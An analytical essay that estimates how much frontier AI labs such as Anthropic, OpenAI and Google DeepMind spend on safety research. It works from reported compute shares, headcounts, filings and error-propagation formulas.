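Many papers don't state how much compute they used, and those that do may not be typical, because researchers have more reason to publish a cost when it is impressively low. Anthropic's $18,000 figure helped show that automated research was practical, so treating it as the cost of an average paper would probably underestimate the total.

List prices have the opposite bias, because a company whose researchers use its own models pays for the computing but not for its own profit margin. If the whole $18,000 were model usage at list price and Anthropic's gross margin were 40 percent, the cost to Anthropic would be $10,800. A reconstruction of spending should use the lower figure. When computing is scarce, there is a case for using the list price because the lab could have sold that capacity to customers, but the lost sales would not appear among its expenses.

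The model under study can add far more to the estimate than either. Gemma Scope used about 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B did, so including that model's whole training cost would raise the estimate from $118,000 to about $900,000. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers need such models to study how the most capable systems behave, which is an argument for counting part of the cost as safety spending. But a lab would usually have trained the model anyway, so stopping the safety research would not save that money.

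A list of papers also leaves out routine safety work on products. Anthropic describes the best method for the early version of Opus 4.8 as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The method used about 2,400 training examples, so if the comparison is between numbers of examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. A broad count of safety spending should include the cost of the production procedure, but a list of papers would include only the experiment that tried to replace it.

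### A lower bound

Adding up the costs of published experiments can give a minimum for what a lab spent on safety experiments. The analyst has to count only the reported experiments, use costs no higher than the lab paid, and leave out the training of models that the lab would have built anyway. The lab must also have paid for the experiments itself, which isn't certain when a paper has university authors. If the analyst scales up the total to allow for unpublished work, the result is no longer a minimum but an estimate that could be too high.

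The lower bound can disprove a claim that a lab spends almost nothing on safety, but it can't show that a lab spends too little or has broken a promise. If OpenAI's published safety experiments for a year cost $8.2 million, that would be less than 2 percent of the $450 million estimate for its pledge. OpenAI could still have spent the rest on experiments it never published.

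## Anthropic's safety share, by staff and by compute

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an internal measurement of safety's share of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Outsiders can't measure this share by adding up published papers. According to a Reuters story, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research from July 13 to July 20 went to safety work. This figure describes compute already used, whereas OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was about future use.

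The 6 percent is a share of research computing, not of money or staff, and it excludes the chips that serve customers. It is a good guide to spending on research compute only if safety jobs run on chips of average cost. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had the company's oldest hardware. If the 6 percent counts chip-hours, and Anthropic's safety researchers used chips that cost half as much per hour as everyone else's, safety's share of the cost would be about 3 percent.

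### What Anthropic counted as safety

The rule for counting research that makes models both safer and more capable can change the result more than any error in measuring the chips. Anthropic called its figure conservative, but news reports differ on the rule it used. According to Soni, Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic left any work that advanced both out of the safety figure.

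These rules differ on projects that mainly improve safety but also help capability a little. Anthropic could have counted such a project as safety under Soni's description, but would have counted it as capability under IT之家's. The following example divides 100 units of research compute to show how much the difference can matter.

| Kind of research | Units of compute |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 4 |
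| Mainly safety, with some benefit to capability | 2 |
| Safety and capability equally | 10 |
| Mainly or only capability | 84 |

The safety share is 4 percent under the rule IT之家 describes and 6 percent under the one Soni describes. A lab that counted all the evenly mixed work as safety would report 16 percent. Anthropic's actual mixture could be very different, and the 6 percent alone doesn't show how much mixed work there was.

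Anthropic also left out its safeguards classifiers, the programs that check conversations for misuse such as attempts to build weapons. IT之家 reports that these run on a separate part of Anthropic's compute. They run while customers use Claude, so their cost grows with sales rather than with research. A broad measure of safety's share should count them in both safety spending and the total.

### One week, without an outside check

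Safety's share of research compute in a given week can depend on whether a large training run is under way. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 research chips, a large training run uses 40 and other capability research uses 54. When the run ends, the lab moves those 40 chips to serving customers. Safety's share of research compute rises from 6 percent to 10 percent, although the safety teams have the same number of chips as before.

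The share could also jump in a week when safety researchers are testing a new model before its release. The July figure doesn't show whether that week was typical. Soni says Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a year of weekly figures would even out most of these swings.

When Anthropic published the 6 percent figure, nobody outside the company had verified it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called its measurements a prototype and listed independent verification among the unsolved problems in comparing labs. Anthropic said it planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor figures like these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company had begun working with such evaluators by November.

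Giving outsiders access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, not how much of that research was for safety. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Records of what each chip was doing would presumably raise the same concern, so even a verified safety share might be published only as a single number.

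*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed system. A lab would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The lab would also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those it had classed as not advancing capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Readers could use the descriptions to judge whether the label was fair.

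Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a lab had good reason to cheat. They designed the system to verify a large cut in capability research. If they mean 6 percent of all the lab's compute, the error could be as large as the whole safety budget, and the audit would be too imprecise to check a figure like Anthropic's.

### Two meanings of 12 percent

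News reports of Anthropic's measurement also give a figure of 12 percent, but they differ on what it refers to. Soni writes that safety's share rose to 12 percent "for research carried out by AI itself", and IT之家 reads it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12 percent as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not it concerned safety.

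The two versions answer different questions. If Soni and IT之家 are right, safety's share was twice as high in research done by AI as in research overall, so it must have been lower in the rest:

Safety's share of other research = (6% − 12% × AI-driven share of compute) ÷ (1 − AI-driven share of compute)

If AI-driven research took a fifth of research compute, for example, safety's share of the rest was 4.5 percent. AI-driven research can't have taken more than half, because its safety work would then have exceeded the total Anthropic counted. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research took 12 percent of research compute, and anywhere from none to half of that could have gone to safety.

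Soni and IT之家 are more likely to be right. IT之家 gives details that Soni's story doesn't have, including a sample of about 15,000 research tasks that Anthropic used for another measurement, so it probably worked from Anthropic's post instead of copying Reuters. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that they are right. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, which gives its version some support because a lab that wanted such a limit would need to know how much they use. The number of reports on each side can't settle what Anthropic measured, so it is safer not to base an estimate on the 12 percent.

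A phrase such as "12 percent for AI-driven research" could be read either way if the writer doesn't say what the percentage is a share of. An analyst might also mistake the 12 percent for a corrected figure for all safety research, which would double the 6 percent estimate that all three reports agree on.

### How many people work on safety

Safety staff are harder to count than chips because a researcher can split their time between safety and other work. Existing counts also cover different groups of people.

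OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company broke it up in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), down from about 30. Some people are in both the 25 and the 30, and neither count is meant to include staff who work to prevent misuse of ChatGPT.

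If OpenAI's headcount grew at a steady percentage rate after late 2023, it had about 1,100 employees in May 2024 and 1,400 in August. On that estimate, the Superalignment team was about 2 percent of the staff in May, and Kokotajlo's 16 people were about 1 percent in August. Both are shares of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, and would be higher as shares of researchers alone.

Google DeepMind's main team for these risks, AGI Safety and Alignment, announced in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. It had therefore almost doubled in under two years. Without a starting number, these rates don't give a headcount, and they don't show whether the team grew faster than the rest of the lab.

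The most reliable figure for Anthropic is its total headcount, about 5,300 in mid-2026. A count of safety staff would depend on which teams it included. Some researchers study how to train models to behave well, some study what happens inside them, and some try to provoke dangerous behavior. Other staff build safeguards, which Anthropic left out of its 6 percent compute figure, so any comparison with that figure should exclude those staff too.

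Such a count could be compared with the 6 percent. If half of Anthropic's employees did research, 6 percent of those researchers would be about 160 people. A reliable count well above 160 would then mean that safety had a larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its research chips.

Safety's share of authors on published papers would greatly overstate its share of staff, because labs publish a lot of their safety research and keep most of their capability research secret.

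### From two shares to one

A lab's safety spending on research has two main parts, and each needs its own share:

Safety spending = research payroll × safety's share of payroll + research compute × safety's share of compute

A headcount gives the share of payroll only if safety researchers earn as much as other researchers. If they don't, the analyst has to adjust it:

Safety's share of payroll = safety's share of research staff × (average pay of safety staff ÷ average pay of all research staff)

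If safety researchers are 10 percent of the research staff but earn 70 percent of the average, they account for 7 percent of the research payroll.

Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on its research payroll and $5 billion on research compute. Safety accounts for 10 percent of the payroll, or $0.2 billion, and 6 percent of the compute, or $0.3 billion. Safety spending is therefore $0.5 billion, or 7.1 percent of the $7 billion research budget. If the lab also spends $5 billion on serving customers, marketing and everything else, safety is 4.2 percent of all spending.

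The 7.1 percent is a weighted average of 10 percent and 6 percent, and it is closer to 6 because the lab spends much more on chips than on researchers. An analyst who assumed that staff share equaled spending share would estimate safety spending at $0.7 billion, which is 40 percent too high. The two shares are equal only if safety has the same share of payroll and compute, or if the errors happen to cancel.

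In 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have had about 2 percent of the company's staff and, according to the *New Yorker*, 1 to 2 percent of its computing power. Either figure would have given roughly the same estimate of the team's share of spending. But both figures are rough, and they cover only one team at one company. Their similarity also doesn't mean the team had the right amount of staff or computing power.

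The choice of denominator matters even when an analyst looks only at compute. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a lab might disclose. Research that advances capability takes 64 percent of compute, other research 4 percent, safeguards classifiers 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent. Serving customers takes the remaining 21 percent, including 2 percent that also produces training data. The table counts the other research as safety research and shows several safety shares that an honest analyst could calculate from this disclosure.

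| What counts as safety | Measured against | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Safety research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

Anthropic's 6 percent is the same kind of figure as the 5.9 percent in the table. The match isn't evidence about Anthropic, because Dean and Larsen's numbers are invented.

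Safety's share of research compute also has the weakness that it rises when a lab cuts its other research. In Dean and Larsen's version of a coordinated slowdown, capability work falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. (The 66 percent includes the customer use that feeds into training.) If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research would rise from about 6 percent to 17 percent without any additional safety experiments. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated to slow down. Anyone comparing figures from before and after such a change would need the amount of safety compute as well as its share.

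### Low priority or little need for chips

Critics could argue that a company founded to make AI safe gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, and gives capability research and other work about sixteen times as much. Compute is scarce at every frontier lab, so giving chips to one team means refusing them to another. On this view, how managers allocate compute is a better guide to a lab's priorities than its mission statement.

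Anthropic responds, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share doesn't directly measure the total effort. This argument has some merit. Anthropic's experiment with nine AI agents cost only about $18,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers and designing a better test may use almost no compute, in which case their salary is nearly the whole cost.

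An auditor can also check records of chips more easily than records of what researchers were thinking about. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is a good reason to publish the compute figure, but not to treat it as the lab's whole safety effort.

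How much a safety team loses by having few chips depends on how well its people can substitute for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for progress in AI software:

Progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With these exponents, doubling labor raises progress by 46 percent, and doubling compute raises it by 37 percent.

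The same formula was not built to describe safety research, but if it applied, a team with 10 percent of a lab's researchers and 6 percent of its compute would make about 80 percent of the progress it would make with 10 percent of both. If safety research depended more on people, with exponents of 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for compute, the figure would be 90 percent. So Anthropic could be right that safety research needs fewer chips, and its safety teams could still get noticeably more done with more chips.

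How much compute researchers use is also a poor guide to how much they need. Researchers who expect a manager to refuse them 10,000 chips will design an experiment for ten. They will then use small models, and readers of their papers could conclude that safety research naturally needs little compute. But experiments on small models can't show whether a method still works on the most capable ones, and Anthropic's low-compute method from April did not carry over.

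AI agents complicate the comparison further, because they use compute to do work that staff would otherwise do. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, or five to six for every employee. If a safety team uses agents instead of hiring, its share of staff stays the same while its share of compute rises. If safety's share of AI-driven research was 12 percent, its share of the work done by agents was probably higher than one would infer from its share of overall compute. That would somewhat support Anthropic's answer, but it depends on the disputed reading of the figure.

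Several kinds of evidence could help outsiders tell the two explanations apart.

| Evidence | If safety has low priority | If safety needs people more than chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research staff | Also around 6 percent | Well above 6 percent |
| Requests for compute | Managers refuse or delay many of them | Managers approve nearly all of them |
| A trial that gives a safety team more chips | The team gets much more done | The team gets little more done |
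| Hiring | Few open safety positions | Many open positions that are hard to fill |

The most direct test would be a trial in which a lab doubles one safety team's compute for three months and compares its work with that of a similar team. People with no stake in the result would need to judge the quality of the research. The staff share is easier to publish but less decisive, because a lab could have many safety researchers simply because the work needs people, and still give them too few chips.

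Labs probably already have records of safety teams' requests for compute. The reported refusals of the Superalignment team's requests suggest that safety was a low priority at OpenAI. Anthropic's records would also be useful, but a high approval rate would be weaker evidence than a low one, because researchers who expect a refusal may never ask.

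## From a total to a safety figure: a worked example with its errors

An analyst can turn Anthropic's 6 percent into dollars by estimating how much the company spent on research compute. The third quarter of 2026 is the best period for this, because Anthropic has filed a compute total for it and the week that it measured in July falls within it. The calculation is:

Safety compute = total compute × research share × safety's share of research compute

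| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $9.86 billion | Filed |
| Share used for research | 50 percent | Assumed |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6 percent | Company-reported |
| Safety compute | About $300 million | Calculated |

The total is the firmest input, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that it is unaudited. The quarter matters because Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, according to You. At that pace, a total from one quarter earlier would be too low by a factor of about 1.4.

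The research share is a guess. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 implies 60 percent, and its estimate for OpenAI that year was roughly half. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than its compute spending, so serving customers probably now accounts for a larger share of that spending.

Revenue provides a rough check on the split between research and serving customers. If half of the compute served customers, it cost $4.9 billion, or 29 percent of the quarter's revenue. Epoch AI estimated that serving customers cost 60 percent of revenue in 2025. At that ratio, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the whole compute bill, so Anthropic must have spent a smaller share of revenue on it. Outsiders can't tell how much smaller, so the research share could easily be 40 or 60 percent.

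### Adding staff

If Anthropic's headcount grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 4,700 during the quarter. Suppose that half of these people did research and that a tenth of the researchers, or 235 people, worked on safety. The assumed tenth is higher than 6 percent because Anthropic argues that safety research needs relatively little compute.

Anthropic's average employee cost $1.93 million at an annual rate in the first half of 2026, so 235 people would cost about $110 million for the quarter, about 70 percent of it in stock. Adding the compute gives roughly $410 million, or 2.3 percent of Anthropic's $17.52 billion of operating expenses. If those expenses excluded the $2.0 billion charge for employees' donations, the share would be 2.6 percent.

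### How the errors combine

Suppose that the true value of an input could be up to 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. Its error factor is then 1.5. When an analyst multiplies several inputs, the errors combine as follows, provided they are independent:

Combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the error factors of the three inputs. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the squares of independent errors add. The square root and the exponential then turn the sum back into a factor. If each input has a 90 percent chance of being within its factor, the result has about the same chance of being within the combined factor. This assumes each input is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high.

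The factors below are illustrative. The factor for the total allows for services other than AI computing in the "infrastructure" part of the expense.

| Input | Error factor | Range | (ln f)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1.05 | $9.4–10.4 billion | 0.002 |
| Research share | 1.4 | 36–70 percent | 0.113 |
| Safety's share | 1.5 | 4–9 percent | 0.164 |
| Safety compute | 1.7 | $180–510 million | 0.280 |

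If all three inputs were off by their full factors in the same direction, the combined factor would be 1.05 × 1.4 × 1.5, or 2.2. The formula gives 1.7 because independent errors often partly cancel.

The error in safety's share accounts for 59 percent of the sum of squares, the error in the research share for 40 percent, and the error in the compute total for 1 percent. Knowing safety's share exactly would lower the combined error factor from 1.7 to 1.4, but knowing the compute total exactly would leave it at 1.7.

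If Anthropic had published no safety share, an analyst might have allowed a factor of 3 (2 to 18 percent) instead of 1.5. The combined factor would then be about 3.2 and the range $95 million to $950 million. The high end would be ten times the low end, instead of about three times.

Even that wider range understates the possible error, because it is still centered on 6 percent. Without Anthropic's figure, the analyst might have started from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly received 1 to 2 percent of that company's computing power. Applying 1.5 percent to Anthropic's whole compute bill gives about $150 million.

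The staff estimate is less certain than the compute estimate. The share of employees who do research is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, safety's share of those researchers by a factor of 2, and pay by a factor of 1.3. The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.3, which gives a range of $50 million to $250 million.

Adding staff to compute requires a different rule, because errors in a sum combine in dollars. The compute figure could be $210 million too low and the staff figure $140 million too low. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors is about $250 million. The same calculation for how much each figure could be too high gives about $130 million. The $410 million total therefore ranges from roughly $280 million to $660 million, or 1.6 to 3.8 percent of operating expenses.

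### Shared biases

The formula treats errors as random and independent, but some push the result in one direction. For example, the calculation applies shares of computing to a bill in dollars, which works only if every use of the chips costs the same per hour. Anthropic's costs were unusually uneven in the third quarter, when its bill included $5.0 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third.

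Suppose that the short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour and that Anthropic used all of it to serve customers. Research could then have used half of the computing but accounted for only 37 percent of the bill, which would lower the estimate for safety from $300 million to $220 million. If safety teams also had older chips that cost half as much per hour as other researchers' chips, the estimate would fall to about $110 million, well below the $180 million at the bottom of the range, even though neither assumption is extreme.

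Errors in two inputs can also cancel. Suppose that safety work uses 3 of every 100 chips. If Anthropic counts 50 of the 100 as research, safety's share of research is 6 percent. If it counts only 40, perhaps because it classes generating training data as inference, the share is 7.5 percent. Multiplying the number of research chips by safety's share gives 3 chips either way. An analyst who takes the 40 from one source and the 6 percent from another gets 2.4 chips, which is 20 percent too low.

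Shared errors also matter when an analyst adds several estimates. Denain and Wu used 80 percent ranges for chip prices and utilization in most training. Putting those ranges into the formula leaves the cost of a run uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, even when the number of operations is known.

Suppose a company made five runs of 10²⁴ operations each, at a central cost of $2.6 million per run. If the runs had the same price and utilization, as Denain and Wu assumed, their total cost would be between $7.5 million and $22 million. If the errors were independent from run to run, the range would shrink to about $11 million to $18 million.

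Estimates for different labs can also constrain one another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five leading developers together probably used less than half. If all five were at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for their chips, they would have used between half and three quarters. So if the world total is right, some of the high estimates must be wrong.

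### Two estimates from one leak

Averaging three estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3 if the estimates are independent, but leaves it at 1.5 if they are all based on the same leaked document.

Three estimates of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending look independent but come from one leak. Longterm Wiki gives about $7 billion in total, with $5 billion for research and $2 billion for inference. Denain and Wu also use $5 billion for research. Both took their figures from Epoch AI's original estimate, which rests on leaked investor documents, so an analyst should count all three as one source. If those documents understated inference, as later evidence suggests, all three estimates have the same error.

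### Disputes over definitions

Disagreement about what counts as safety comes from differing definitions rather than random error, so more measurement won't settle it. If a tenth of Anthropic's research compute went to work that helped safety and capability equally, counting all of it as safety would raise the estimate from $300 million to about $800 million. With the same error factor of 1.7, the higher estimate ranges from $470 million to $1.3 billion, which barely overlaps with the original range.

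A definition's purpose affects what it includes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than leave capability work outside the limit. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for a limit on compute, but the first would understate safety's share, and the second would be a mistake when counting staff.

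Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest workable definition would class everything an AI company does as capability work. Safety's share would then be zero, and no error factor applied to 6 percent can produce zero. An analyst should calculate the share separately under each definition and give each result its own range.

Accounting differences cause a similar problem when an analyst compares labs. Anthropic's bill includes the computing used to serve sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI's bill left this out before 2026. Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to move that computing to research. Including it lowers research's share of Anthropic's bill, even if the two labs' research programs are the same size.

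### How the earlier methods compare

The next table compares the earlier estimates. The errors come from later filings where those exist, and otherwise from the spread between plausible answers.

| Source | Quantity recovered | Typical error | Direction of bias | Is safety visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tax returns | The charity's spending | Almost none to 2018 | Far too low for the lab after 2018 | Named in 2016, without a cost |
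| DeepMind's British accounts | One company's costs | Unknown for the whole lab | Too low | No |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss | OpenAI's quarterly net loss | Answers from $11.4 billion to $15.2 billion | Too high as a measure of spending | No |
| SpaceX's 2025 segment accounts | Costs of xAI and X together | Unknown for xAI alone | Too high | No |
| Estimates of labs' chips | Computing capacity | High end 1.3 to 2.7 times the low end | Unclear | No |
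| OpenAI's forecasts from early in the year | Cash burn | 14 percent for 2025, about 80 percent for 2026 | Too low | No |
| Chips, power and time for GPT-4 | Cost of one final training run | A factor of 2 between owning and renting | Ownership method probably too low | No |
| OpenAI's 2024 compute bill | Research compute | $3 billion to $7 billion, around $5 billion | Unclear | No |
| Leaked figures for Anthropic in 2025 | Compute and total expenses | 7 percent for compute, 23 percent for the total | Too low | No |
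| Compute contracts spread evenly | One year's compute | Possibly 4 to 11 times in the first year | Too high at first | No |
| Headcount and pay at OpenAI | Staff cost | A factor of 4, or 1.3 once stock pay is known | Depends on the pay data | Only with a count of safety staff |
| Published safety papers | Minimum cost of experiments | Possibly tenfold or more | Too low | Yes |
| Anthropic's own measurement | Safety's share of research compute | Unknown | Too low if mixed work counts as safety | Yes |

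Only published papers and Anthropic's measurement help estimate safety spending, and neither gives a lab's total. An analyst has to combine them with another source, which adds that source's errors. Averaging the methods' estimates wouldn't remove most of the bias, because more of them are too low than too high.

### The same calculation for Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google publishes neither DeepMind's compute bill nor its safety share, so the calculation starts with chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, each costing about $9,200 a year, judging by OpenAI's spending. The table assumes an even split between research and inference and uses Anthropic's 6 percent for the safety share. The error factor for chips comes from Epoch AI's range, and the other error factors are assumptions.

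| Step | Result for 2025 | Error factor of this step | Combined factor so far | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.58 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 million |
| × $9,200 per chip | $14.5 billion | 1.5 | 1.9 | $7.8–27 billion |
| × 50 percent for research | $7.3 billion | 1.6 | 2.2 | $3.3–16 billion |
| × 6 percent for safety | $440 million | 3 | 3.8 | $110 million–1.7 billion |

The last step widens the range most, accounting for two thirds of the sum of squares. A factor of 3 may be too small, because nothing links DeepMind's safety share to Anthropic's.

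OpenAI's total is easier to estimate. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if the same shares apply, $1.5 billion of that would go to safety.

The plan could still be too low. In April 2026, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $79 billion, about a fifth more than the two companies expected.

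With factors of 1.2 for the total, 1.4 for the research share and 3 for safety's share, OpenAI's combined factor is 3.2, and the range is about $0.5 billion to $4.8 billion. OpenAI's compute total is much more certain than DeepMind's, but this barely narrows the range, because the safety share is equally unknown at both labs.

If Google published DeepMind's exact compute bill but no safety share, the combined factor for DeepMind would fall only from 3.8 to 3.3. If it instead published a safety share as reliable as Anthropic's, the factor would fall to 2.4.
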